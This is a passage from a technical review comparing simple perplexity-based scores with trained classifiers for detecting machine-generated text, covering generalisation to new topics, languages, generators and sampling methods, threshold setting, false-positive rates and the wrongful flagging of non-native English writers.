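Choosing another small model could achieve a good part of this improvement without any stored text. On the same four generators, the implicit reward paper reports an AUROC of 0.80 for raw log-perplexity with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, while Wong and colleagues report 0.63 with unadapted GPT-Neo. The two papers may have prepared the texts differently, however.

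The adaptation partly carried over to unfamiliar generators. When the stored texts came from one DetectRL generator and the test texts from the other three, Binoculars' average F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.91. With texts on unfamiliar topics, it rose from 0.77 to 0.91. Wong and colleagues don't report these tests for log-perplexity.

The choice of original scoring model still mattered after adaptation. On five commercial assistants, the average AUROC was 0.95 with the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B, 0.94 with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, 0.91 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 with the untuned Falcon-7B. Instruction tuning again made a large difference at a fixed size, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the older GPT-Neo, which is about a third its size.

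### Choosing a scoring model

A user who expects text from large commercial assistants has little reason to run a large open model. An instruction-tuned model of 1 or 2 billion parameters is a reasonable first candidate for log-perplexity and log-rank, with an older small model such as OPT-125M or GPT-Neo as a comparison. Both run on ordinary hardware. The small candidates matter more if the text might come from a small open model run on a laptop, because a large scoring model could rate such text as more human than human writing. For languages other than English, the user should first exclude any model that had little training in that language.

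A commercial scoring model may add a few hundredths of AUROC, but the user must send every text to the company and pay for each one. The company can also change or withdraw the service. Wong and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 service no longer returns the probabilities that *Glimpse* relied on. A downloaded open model stays the same, so a threshold chosen for it remains valid for the same kind of text.

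Published rankings can only narrow the choice of scoring model, because most are based on generators from 2024 or earlier. OPT-125M was among the best scoring models in the Mireshghallah study, but log-perplexity with OPT-125M reached only 0.51 to 0.63 on the three 2026 assistants described in the previous section. A user should therefore test a few candidates on human texts of the relevant kind and on fresh samples from the assistants people are likely to use.

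The test set needs enough texts to distinguish the candidate scoring models. With 50 human and 50 machine texts, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the model with the highest AUROC may have come first by chance. Measuring the chosen model again on texts not used to choose it gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

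## Which detectors hold up on unfamiliar text

Supporters of log-perplexity and log-rank often concede that trained classifiers do better on text like their training data, but expect the simple scores to do better on everything else. The failures of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors on text from GPT-4 and later models seem to support this view, but they may reflect old and narrow training data rather than a weakness of all classifiers. Those detectors were trained only on English text and GPT-2's imitations of it. A proper test would compare the simple scores with several classifiers, including newer ones, on the same unfamiliar text.

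Unfamiliar text may differ from a detector's training data in topic (including the kind of writing), language, generator or sampling method. Many experiments change two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure.

### Why a classifier can fail where a threshold does not

Training gives weight to any cue that separates the human examples from the machine ones, whether or not that cue exists elsewhere. Suppose 95% of the machine texts and 5% of the human ones contain a bulleted list, only because of how the examples were collected. A more general sign of machine writing, such as sentences of very even length, occurs in 70% of the machine texts and 30% of the human ones. If the two signs occur independently within each group, a logistic regression will add ln (0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 to its sum when a text has a list and subtract 2.94 when it doesn't. Sentence evenness will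 add or subtract only ln (0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85, which is too little to change a classification based on the list.

Suppose a classifier relies on whether a text contains a list, and is right about 95% of texts like its training examples. On a new topic where half of the human texts and half of the machine texts contain lists, it is right only 50% of the time. A detector that used only sentence length would be right 70% of the time on both the familiar texts and the new topic. The "Final Answer:" heading in Condrey's experiment was a real cue of this kind.

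Log-perplexity and log-rank can't pick up such cues because a user can adjust only the threshold. But this also means that examples can't correct the rule that predictable text is likely to be machine-generated. If a new generator writes less predictable text than people do, a classifier can learn this from samples, while a threshold on log-perplexity will keep flagging human text instead.

### New topics

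Mitchell and colleagues tested the RoBERTa detectors in 2023 on 200 texts from each of three collections. The detectors did well on English news but poorly on German news and on long PubMed answers to medical questions. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that zero-shot methods in general adapt relatively easily to new topics and languages. But they name only one such method, DetectGPT, in reporting the test, so the result is not evidence for log-perplexity or log-rank.

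Another experiment in the same paper did include log-perplexity. It used 150 texts of each kind from GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3 first, then for Jurassic-2.

| Detector | PubMed answers | News | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Smaller RoBERTa detector | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.77 |
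| Larger RoBERTa detector | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.83 |

Both generators were new to the RoBERTa detectors, while log-perplexity had the advantage of using each generator's own probabilities. The larger RoBERTa detector still beat log-perplexity in all six comparisons, including the two on medical answers. With 150 texts in each group, these AUROCs have a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap on medical answers alone might be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result in every comparison. Medical answers were hard for log-perplexity as well as the classifiers. DetectGPT did much better on them. Neither it nor log-perplexity needs training, so the reason must be DetectGPT's correction.

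*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of topics and classifiers. The team collected almost 15,000 human documents of eight kinds and had 11 generators, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, write a text for each document's title, which produced about 509,000 machine texts. The MAGE team had trained its own classifiers on its earlier collection, which covered 27 generators and ten kinds of text. Dugan and colleagues instead ran 12 ready-made detectors with their default settings to find out how well existing detectors generalise.

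For each detector and each kind of text, the threshold was chosen to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, and the detector was then scored on the share of machine texts it caught. The comparison does not include log-perplexity or log-rank. The closest detector in it is GLTR, with the smallest GPT-2 as the scoring model and a cut-off at rank 10, so its score depends on how many tokens are among the model's ten most likely. The table compares GLTR with three classifiers: the larger of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors, a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions, and RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing program.

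| Kind of text | GLTR | RoBERTa (GPT-2) | RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 66.9% | 69.8% | 45.1% | 88.0% |
| Wikipedia | 64.3% | 59.5% | 48.7% | 76.8% |
| Reddit posts | 65.7% | 54.1% | 44.6% | 71.8% |
| Book summaries | 74.0% | 62.4% | 53.5% | 84.5% |
| Scientific abstracts | 62.0% | 58.9% | 72.3% | 66.7% |
| Film reviews | 67.3% | 58.2% | 65.3% | 14.1% |
| Poems | 34.8% | 24.4% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
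| Recipes | 67.2% | 67.2% | 5.9% | 88.5% |

GLTR caught between 62% and 74% of the machine texts of every kind except poems. RADAR caught more than GLTR of every kind except film reviews, where it caught only 14% overall and fewer than 1% of those by ChatGPT and GPT-4. The ChatGPT classifier did best of the four detectors on abstracts but missed almost every recipe. GLTR's rank test was therefore steadier than these two classifiers, but RADAR was usually more accurate.

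RADAR went wrong on the film reviews because it gave many human ones a high score. Keeping wrongful flags at 5% required a threshold of 0.997 for film reviews, but only 0.016 for recipes. GLTR's thresholds ranged only from 0.73 for abstracts to 0.86 for recipes. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a classifier's scores tend to crowd near 0 and 1. But using RADAR with a single threshold of 0.5 would have flagged more than 5% of human film reviews, and using GLTR with its threshold for abstracts would have flagged more than 5% of human recipes.

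The training topic also affects how well a classifier transfers. *C-HAT-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for Chinese text, reports results for the same classifier trained separately on news, law, questions and answers, encyclopedia articles and literature. After training on news, it averaged 87% accuracy on the other four topics. After training on questions and answers, it averaged 80% on the other four, with only 62% on law. These figures overstate accuracy on unfamiliar topics because the developers chose each threshold using labelled texts from the test topic. They used a standard criterion that *TSM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of Wikipedia editing tasks, also applies to training-free detectors.

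The experiment did not include the simple scores, but topic also affected training-free detectors elsewhere in the benchmark. Legal texts were generally the easiest for them to classify, and literature and news the hardest. That order changed little with how the machine text was produced. For ready-made classifiers, the hardest topic varied between settings.

### New generators

The same RAID tests allow a comparison by generator. These are some of the results, again with 5% of human texts wrongly flagged:

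| Generator | GLTR | RoBERTa (GPT-2) | RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66.6% | 96.3% | 36.7% | 64.7% |
| GPT-3 | 85.1% | 72.4% | 54.2% | 88.6% |
| ChatGPT | 81.4% | 53.7% | 66.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 53.7% | 33.8% | 30.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 81.6% | 56.7% | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| MPT-30B, raw text predictor | 35.4% | 52.6% | 17.8% | 58.0% |
| All 11 generators | 62.6% | 56.7% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

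OpenAI's detector beat GLTR by 30 percentage points on text from GPT-2, the generator it was trained on, but lost to GLTR on nine of the other ten generators. The ChatGPT classifier lost to GLTR even on ChatGPT's text, because it was trained on answers to questions and the test used a different kind of writing.

RADAR was trained on human web pages, an open language model's output and paraphrases, yet it caught more text than GLTR for eight of the 11 generators, with a lead of 22 points on GPT-4. The best detector overall was the commercial product Originality, at 85%, followed by Binoculars at 80%. All 11 generators date from 2023 or earlier. In later tests by Kempton and colleagues, log-perplexity and log-rank caught very few texts by three assistants from 2026 when the threshold was strict.

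The RAID classifiers differ in age, size and training method, so their results don't isolate the effect of a new generator. *Detecting the Machine* comes closer. It uses two collections of human and machine answers to questions: HC3, with machine answers from ChatGPT, and ELI5, with machine answers from a chat version of Mistral-7B. The researchers matched the lengths of human and machine answers to within 20%, trained each classifier on one collection and tested it on both. Perplexity needed no training, and the table gives its range over five scoring models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families.

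| Detector | HC3, trained on HC3 | HC3, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ELECTRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Decision trees on over 60 style measures | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
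| Small network trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees on 22 style measures | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity, no training | 0.89–0.92 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.90–0.93 |

ELECTRA, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 are relatives of BERT and, like RoBERTa, were pretrained on large text collections before the researchers fine-tuned them. Every classifier did worse on the collection it had not trained on, but RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT still beat perplexity there, whichever of the two collections they had trained on. The small network was nearly perfect on the collection it had trained on but clearly worse than perplexity on the other. A high score on familiar text therefore did not predict which classifier would transfer well.

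About 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations, so the topic changed less than the paper implies by describing this as a change of domain. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the change of generator and its settings. The overlap in topic also means that the experiment provides little evidence of how well perplexity or the classifiers would work on recipes or film reviews.

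A perplexity threshold also transferred easily between HC3 and ELI5 because their human texts were similar. Under the smallest GPT-2, human answers had a median perplexity of 44 in HC3 and 40 in ELI5, while machine answers had medians of 11 and 18, so a threshold of about 25 would separate most of the human and machine answers in either collection. The classifiers transferred less well. After training on HC3, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.97 on ELI5, but its accuracy at the usual cut-off of 0.5 was only 80% because it gave many human answers a high score. DeBERTa-v3 gave human ELI5 answers an average score of 0.85, and its accuracy was 57%.

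The researchers also tested the classifiers trained on HC3 against five more open models, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. On HC3's questions, RoBERTa's AUROC was at least 0.976 for each model. On ELI5's questions, it dropped to 0.86 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested. DeBERTa-v3 scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on ELI5 whichever model wrote the answers, so the cause was probably the human texts or its training rather than any one generator.

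When the researchers measured similarity using a language model's internal representations, classifiers tended to do worse on generators whose text was closer to their training examples. The two Qwen2.5 models, for example, were the closest to ChatGPT but caused some of the largest drops in AUROC. Most of the correlations were too weak to rule out chance, but they provide no support for using such a measure to predict whether a classifier will work on a new generator.

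On DetectRL, log-perplexity had an AUROC of 0.63 or 0.80, depending on the scoring model, as reported in earlier sections. Without training on DetectRL, three of Thorat's tiny classifiers scored 0.77 to 0.86, and the larger, broadly trained one scored 0.94. The comparison is rough because the papers may have used different parts of DetectRL, and the other collections may include some of the same generators. But the broadly trained classifier's lead is large, and log-perplexity doesn't clearly beat even the tiny classifiers.

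### New sampling methods

Simple scores are most at risk from a change in sampling, because it can make machine text less predictable than human text. Dugan and colleagues had the open generators write each text in four ways, using either the most likely token every time or pure sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty of 1.2. This penalty is stronger than the mild one Dubois and colleagues tested. The table shows the share of texts caught for three raw text predictors (GPT-2, Mistral and MPT) and three chat assistants (versions of Llama 2, Mistral and MPT).

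| Sampling method | Raw: GLTR | Raw: RoBERTa (GPT-2) | Raw: RADAR | Chat: GLTR | Chat: RoBERTa (GPT-2) | Chat: RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Most likely token, with penalty | 56.9% | 43.0% | 63.8% | 67.5% | 41.1% | 77.4% |
| Pure sampling | 44.5% | 67.2% | 48.3% | 83.9% | 71.4% | 85.6% |
| Pure sampling, with penalty | 0.5% | 53.4% | 31.8% | 38.3% | 19.5% | 66.4% |

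When the base models always chose the most likely token, GLTR caught nearly all of their text. When they used pure sampling with a repetition penalty, it caught only 0.5%, less than random flagging would have caught. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each caught 0.6% of the same texts, so correcting for the passage didn't help. MPT's text had an average perplexity of 67 under the largest GPT-2 across all four decoding methods, compared with 21 for human text, so GLTR did worse on MPT than on any other generator.

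OpenAI's detector was trained partly on pure samples, which helps to explain why it still caught 53% of the samples that base models generated with a repetition penalty. GPT-2 is one of the three models in this group, so some of that success is on familiar text. But each model supplied the same number of texts, so even if the detector caught every GPT-2 text, it must have caught at least about 30% of those by Mistral and MPT. GLTR caught less than 1% of them.

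Training helps a detector only if the training examples include the sampling methods used to generate the text it is tested on. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, a detector trained only on top-k text was no better than guessing on pure samples from the same generator. On text from the chat assistants in RAID, OpenAI's detector caught fewer texts than GLTR with every sampling method. RADAR caught more than GLTR whenever the generator used a repetition penalty, and it caught at least 30% of the texts in every case in this comparison.

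Someone who wants to evade detection can do more than change the sampling method, and Dugan and colleagues found that different evasion methods work against different detectors.

### New languages

The German test of 2023 shows that a classifier trained on English may not work in another language, but it doesn't show how the simple scores compare with a classifier trained on several languages. *C-HAT-Bench* provides better evidence and uses newer generators. Six models from 2026 continued, filled in, rewrote or imitated 5,000 Chinese texts by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 are American, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus are Chinese. The table gives AUROCs for three of the 11 conditions and the average of all 11. The score labelled "LogRank" may be raw rank.

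| Detector | Continued from 30 tokens | Deeply rewritten | Written from a detailed prompt | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| LogRank | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SpecDetect (training-free) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BLOOMZ-3B classifier | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT Detector | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
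| Longformer | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| ConDA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| RADAR | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Every detector below LogRank in the table is a trained classifier, except SpecDetect. Log-perplexity did better on average than five of the seven classifiers, though it beat ChatGPT Detector by only about 0.01. OpenAI's English detector was no better than guessing. RADAR, the best of the three classifiers in the English tables above, ranked the texts wrongly more often than correctly.

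The classifier built on BLOOMZ-3B, a multilingual language model, beat log-perplexity by 0.11 on average. It was almost perfect on continuations but had no real advantage on deeply rewritten text. ReMoDetect, which is based on a reward model (a model that predicts how much people will like an assistant's answer), varied less and beat log-perplexity in every condition. These results suggest that a language mismatch can ruin a classifier's performance, but that a suitable classifier can still beat the simple scores in Chinese.

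SpecDetect had the highest average. It uses spectral analysis to measure fluctuations in a text's token probabilities, which log-perplexity averages away. It also needs no training, so these fluctuations were more useful here than anything the seven classifiers had learned. Fast-DetectGPT, another elaborate training-free method, averaged 0.63, below log-perplexity.

Log-perplexity did better on these six models than on the three 2026 assistants that Kempton and colleagues tested, where it scored 0.51 to 0.63. The Chinese texts were much longer than the 200 tokens used in that test, and the two tests also differed in language, scoring model and human texts. The simple scores therefore have some value on current models, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 still makes many errors.

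### Polished text and retraining

Detectors may also be applied to text that a model only polished, which carries fewer traces of the generator. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, polish passages from scientific papers, books and Wikipedia articles. The passages covered three fields (science and technology, the humanities, and the social sciences), which gives 15 combinations of model and field.

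The experiment includes two ready-made classifiers, RADAR and the ChatGPT classifier from the RAID comparison, and two that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the polished texts. The ready-made ones did badly. Log-perplexity had a higher F1 than RADAR in 12 of the 15 combinations and a higher F1 than the ChatGPT classifier in 14, but its own F1 ranged only from 0.48 to 0.81. Half of the texts were human-written, so a detector that labelled every text machine-made would have had an F1 of 0.67. Log-perplexity fell below that in four combinations and log-rank in seven.

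The ChatGPT classifier, a RoBERTa model, scored between 0.28 and 0.74, while the RoBERTa model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned scored at least 0.98 in every combination. Because the classifiers are the same type of model, the older one's failure must come mainly from its training examples. The polished texts contained enough evidence to identify them, but most of it didn't show up in their average predictability.

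The fine-tuned models were tested on familiar text in that comparison. Liu and colleagues then tested detectors on new fields and new generators, keeping the thresholds set on the original texts. They report that fine-tuned classifiers still did best overall, although switching to a new generator caused serious losses in performance. The training-free scores were inconsistent because the best threshold differed a lot between fields, and they performed particularly poorly on text from OpenAI's models. A few labelled examples from the new source raised results by 13% on average when the target was Llama 3.1. The examples also improved results for the training-free scores, which suggests that a badly placed threshold was part of the problem.

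The fine-tuned classifiers were also better than log-perplexity at identifying which model wrote a text. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.82 to 0.88 when it was trained and tested on the same field, and 0.67 to 0.73 when it was trained on the humanities and tested on science, or the reverse. Log-perplexity's F1 was about 0.16 to 0.22 in the same cases, little better than guessing among six sources.

### A tally by kind of shift

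The table lists the main results for each kind of shift. GLTR's rank test stands in for the simple scores in RAID.

| What changed | Where a simple score did better | Where a trained classifier did better |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | GLTR against OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector on six of eight kinds of text, and against RADAR on film reviews | OpenAI's larger detector on medical answers by GPT-3 and Jurassic-2; RADAR on seven of eight kinds of text |
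| Language | Log-perplexity against five of seven classifiers on Chinese | BLOOMZ-3B and ReMoDetect on Chinese |
| Generator | GLTR against OpenAI's larger detector on nine of 11 generators; perplexity against a small network moved between ChatGPT and Mistral | RADAR on eight of 11 generators; RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT moved between ChatGPT and Mistral |
| Sampling method | GLTR against OpenAI's larger detector on open chat assistants | OpenAI's larger detector on pure samples from raw predictors; RADAR on all text with a repetition penalty |

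The simple scores win mostly against classifiers trained on old or narrow data. OpenAI's detectors were trained only on GPT-2 text, and the ChatGPT classifier only on one generator's answers to questions. Pretraining also seems to matter. In *Detecting the Machine*, RoBERTa and the small network were trained on the same answers, but only RoBERTa still outperformed perplexity on the other collection.

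On unfamiliar text, simple scores therefore beat many ready-made classifiers, but often not well-built or recently retrained ones. This makes them useful when nothing better is available. Their failures are also easier to predict. They are likely to fail on text whose generator often picks unlikely tokens, whereas a user could not have predicted RADAR's poor results on film reviews from its good results on news and recipes.

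## Setting a threshold, and who is wrongly flagged

A score with a good AUROC can still miss most machine texts when its threshold is set to flag very few human ones. Suppose the log-perplexities of human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.90. A threshold that flags 5% of human texts catches 57% of machine texts, one that flags 1% catches 30%, and one that flags 0.1% catches 10%. To catch half of the machine texts while flagging 1% of the human ones, the score would need an AUROC of 0.95.

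In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that comes close to this example. It had an AUROC of 0.954 on RAID and caught 45% of GPT-4's texts at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. In the same comparison, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.83 and log-rank 0.82.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 50. The test catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 950. About 25 flags are then right and 9 or 10 are wrong, so more than a quarter of the accused students wrote their own essays. In general,

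right flags / wrong flags = (machine essays / human essays) × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

In this example, the ratio of right to wrong flags is 50/950 × 50%/1%, or about 2.6 right flags for each wrong one. If a machine had written only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the test would give 5 right flags and about 10 wrong ones, even though it would still catch 50% of machine-written essays and wrongly flag 1% of human ones.

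The simple scores also catch fewer than half of the texts written by current assistants. In the test by Kempton and colleagues, log-perplexity caught 5.7% of GPT-5.4's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. With that detection rate, the school would get about 3 correct flags and still 9 or 10 wrong ones.

These calculations assume a false-positive rate of 1% on the essays being tested. If the threshold was set using news articles, the rate on essays may be much higher. Suppose human news articles have an average log-perplexity of 3.4 and human essays 3.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. A threshold of 2.47 flags 1% of the articles but 9% of the essays, which would mean about 88 wrong flags in the school's case.

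In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) applied a log-likelihood threshold to 50-token passages. It wrongly flagged about 5% of the human passages overall, but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and only 0.8% of those from news. A threshold loose enough to flag 5% of the news passages would flag even more of the Wikipedia passages.

### How length changes the errors

Janga and Zhan mainly studied the effect of text length. They cut Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews to between 10 and 200 tokens, and had chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B write passages on the same topics. They computed log-likelihood and log-rank with the smallest GPT-2, and the Binoculars score with the usual pair of Falcon models. In the left half of the table, each length has its own threshold, set to flag 5% of human texts. The right half shows how many human texts are flagged at each length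 when the threshold set for 200-token texts is applied to all lengths.

| Tokens | Machine texts caught: log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars | Human texts flagged, 200-token threshold: log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 24.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
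| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% |

A fixed threshold fails on short texts because an average over fewer tokens varies more. If the human average stays the same at every length, a threshold with false-positive rate α at n₀ tokens has this rate at n tokens:

1 − Φ(z √(n / n₀))

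Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and z is the point with a share α of the curve above it. A false-positive rate of 1% at 200 tokens becomes 12% at 50 tokens. The average Binoculars score for human text stayed the same at shorter lengths, so short human texts often crossed its threshold.

The averages of the simple scores also changed with passage length. Human passages had a mean log-perplexity of 3.46 at 200 tokens and 5.48 at 10 tokens, because the first tokens of a text have little context. A threshold set at 200 tokens, about 2.77, is therefore far below the scores of almost all 10-token passages. It rarely flags human passages of that length, but if the scores are normally distributed with the reported means and spreads, it would also catch only about 1% of the machine passages.

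Separate thresholds for each length fix the false-positive rate. Janga and Zhan compare a new passage with m human passages of the same length and compute

p = (1 + number of human passages that look at least as machine-like) / (m + 1)

The method flags a passage if p is at most 0.05. For example, if 7 of 199 human passages look at least as machine-like, p is 8/200 = 0.04. Over 300 random divisions of the data, it flagged an average of 4.9% to 5.0% of human texts at every length and with every score. A single threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens was less accurate. With log-likelihood, its false-positive rate ranged from 2.1% to 8.3%.

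A better threshold can't make up for the lack of evidence in a short passage, though. At 10 tokens, even with its own threshold, log-likelihood flagged 4.8% of human texts and a smaller share of machine texts. Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts. The estimate is rough, because they tested nothing longer than 200 tokens and their formula assumes that the gap between the human and machine averages doesn't depend on length. The same calculation from the 10-token results gives about 6,000 tokens.

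### How many human samples a threshold needs

The formula for p sets a minimum, because p can't be smaller than 1/(m + 1). A 5% threshold needs at least 19 human samples and a 1% threshold at least 99. Far more are necessary for a reliable result. Janga and Zhan repeatedly drew human samples of different sizes to set a 5% threshold for log-likelihood at 50 tokens, then measured the false-positive rate on other texts:

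| Human samples | Average false-positive rate | Range in 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1% | 0.3–10.1% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 1.9–9.8% |
| 200 | 5.2% | 3.1–8.5% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 3.7–7.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 4.2–6.4% |
| 1,500 | 5.1% | 4.3–6.0% |

A school that sets its threshold from 100 old essays could thus aim for a 5% false-positive rate and get almost 10% without knowing it. The relative error is larger for stricter targets. In simulations with a 1% target, thresholds set from 100 scores gave rates from 0.02% to 3.7%, and thresholds set from 1,000 gave 0.5% to 1.8%. The school would need this many samples for each length and kind of writing it wants to check.

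### When to give no verdict

Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return "insufficient evidence" for every passage of a given length if it catches too few machine texts at that length. They measure the share it catches in a separate set of machine texts and compare the upper end of that share's confidence interval with a chosen minimum. The decision depends only on a passage's length, not its score, so it leaves the false-positive rate unchanged.

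With a minimum of 80%, none of the three scores would give a verdict at any length tested. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would give verdicts. With a minimum of 30%, log-likelihood and log-rank would also give verdicts, but only at 200 tokens.

The 30% minimum seems too low for accusations. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood caught 36% of machine texts overall and flagged about 5% of human ones. Among the school's 1,000 essays, it would flag 18 correctly and 47 or 48 wrongly. Detection also varied widely between generators, with log-likelihood catching 61% of Llama's 200-token passages and 12% of Mistral's. An abstention rule for actual use should therefore account for how common machine text is and require an adequate detection rate for each generator that matters.

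### Why some human writing looks predictable

Some people get low scores because they usually choose predictable words. In the earlier example with four possible tokens, the person who preferred the usual wording had a lower expected log-perplexity than a machine using pure sampling. A small vocabulary can also lower scores, since scoring models tend to rate common words as likely.

Writers have less choice of words in formulaic genres such as methods sections and legal notices, where nobody is expected to vary the standard phrases. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 study by Rashidi and colleagues in which detection software misclassified human-written medical manuscripts, at rates of up to about 8% for some types of journal. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on Russian texts, suggests that some apparent differences between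 groups of writers come from how strictly regulated their writing tasks are. For example, a timed exam essay on a set question leaves less room for variety than a personal blog post.

A text can also be predictable because the scoring model saw it in training. Researchers use this effect in membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under idealised conditions the best score for membership inference is also the best score for detecting the model's own text:

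probability of the text under the model / probability that a person would write it

For detection, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one based on this ratio catches the most machine texts. For membership, the proof assumes a model that reproduces the exact frequencies of its training data. If a text occurs k times among N training texts, its probability under the model is k/N. If people produce it with probability q, the ratio is k/(Nq), the number of copies in the training data divided by the number expected. For example, if half a copy is expected by chance and the data contain five, the ratio is 10, which is strong evidence that someone included the text.

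Real models usually read their training data only once, so they don't match this ideal. But the two tasks also resembled each other in experiments. Koike and colleagues ranked 15 methods on each task, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66. Binoculars ranked first on both, although its developers designed it only for detection.

Log-perplexity measures only the numerator of the ratio, so it can't distinguish machine-written text from text the model has memorised. Corrected scores don't fully solve this. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and three scored below its threshold of 0.901, which classed them as machine-written. The US Constitution had the lowest score, 0.76.

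A student's new essay can't have been in the scoring model's training data, although its quotations and stock phrases may have been. The human texts used to set the threshold are more likely to have been included. If the model was trained on them, their log-perplexities will be unusually low, which lowers the threshold. The test will then flag fewer new human essays than intended, but also miss more machine-generated ones.

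### Non-native English writers

The best-known evidence of unequal flagging comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors from early 2023 on 91 practice or exam essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had clearly lower perplexity under the largest GPT-2 model than the other 73.

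Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have picked up ChatGPT's edits. That can't explain the first result, because the TOEFL essays were flagged less often after ChatGPT edited them.

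The two groups also differed in age and type of task. To compare more similar writers, Liang and colleagues examined abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for the papers' review ratings. The evidence was modest (p = 0.03), and Liang and colleagues did not report false-positive rates for log-perplexity or log-rank themselves.

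In reply, Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English ask for feedback. It correctly classified 99.67% of them, wrongly flagging about 1 in 300, and did equally well on grammar-corrected versions. A corrected score can therefore avoid the errors that Liang and colleagues found, at least on those essays. Hans and colleagues did not test the simple scores on them, so those scores may still make such errors.

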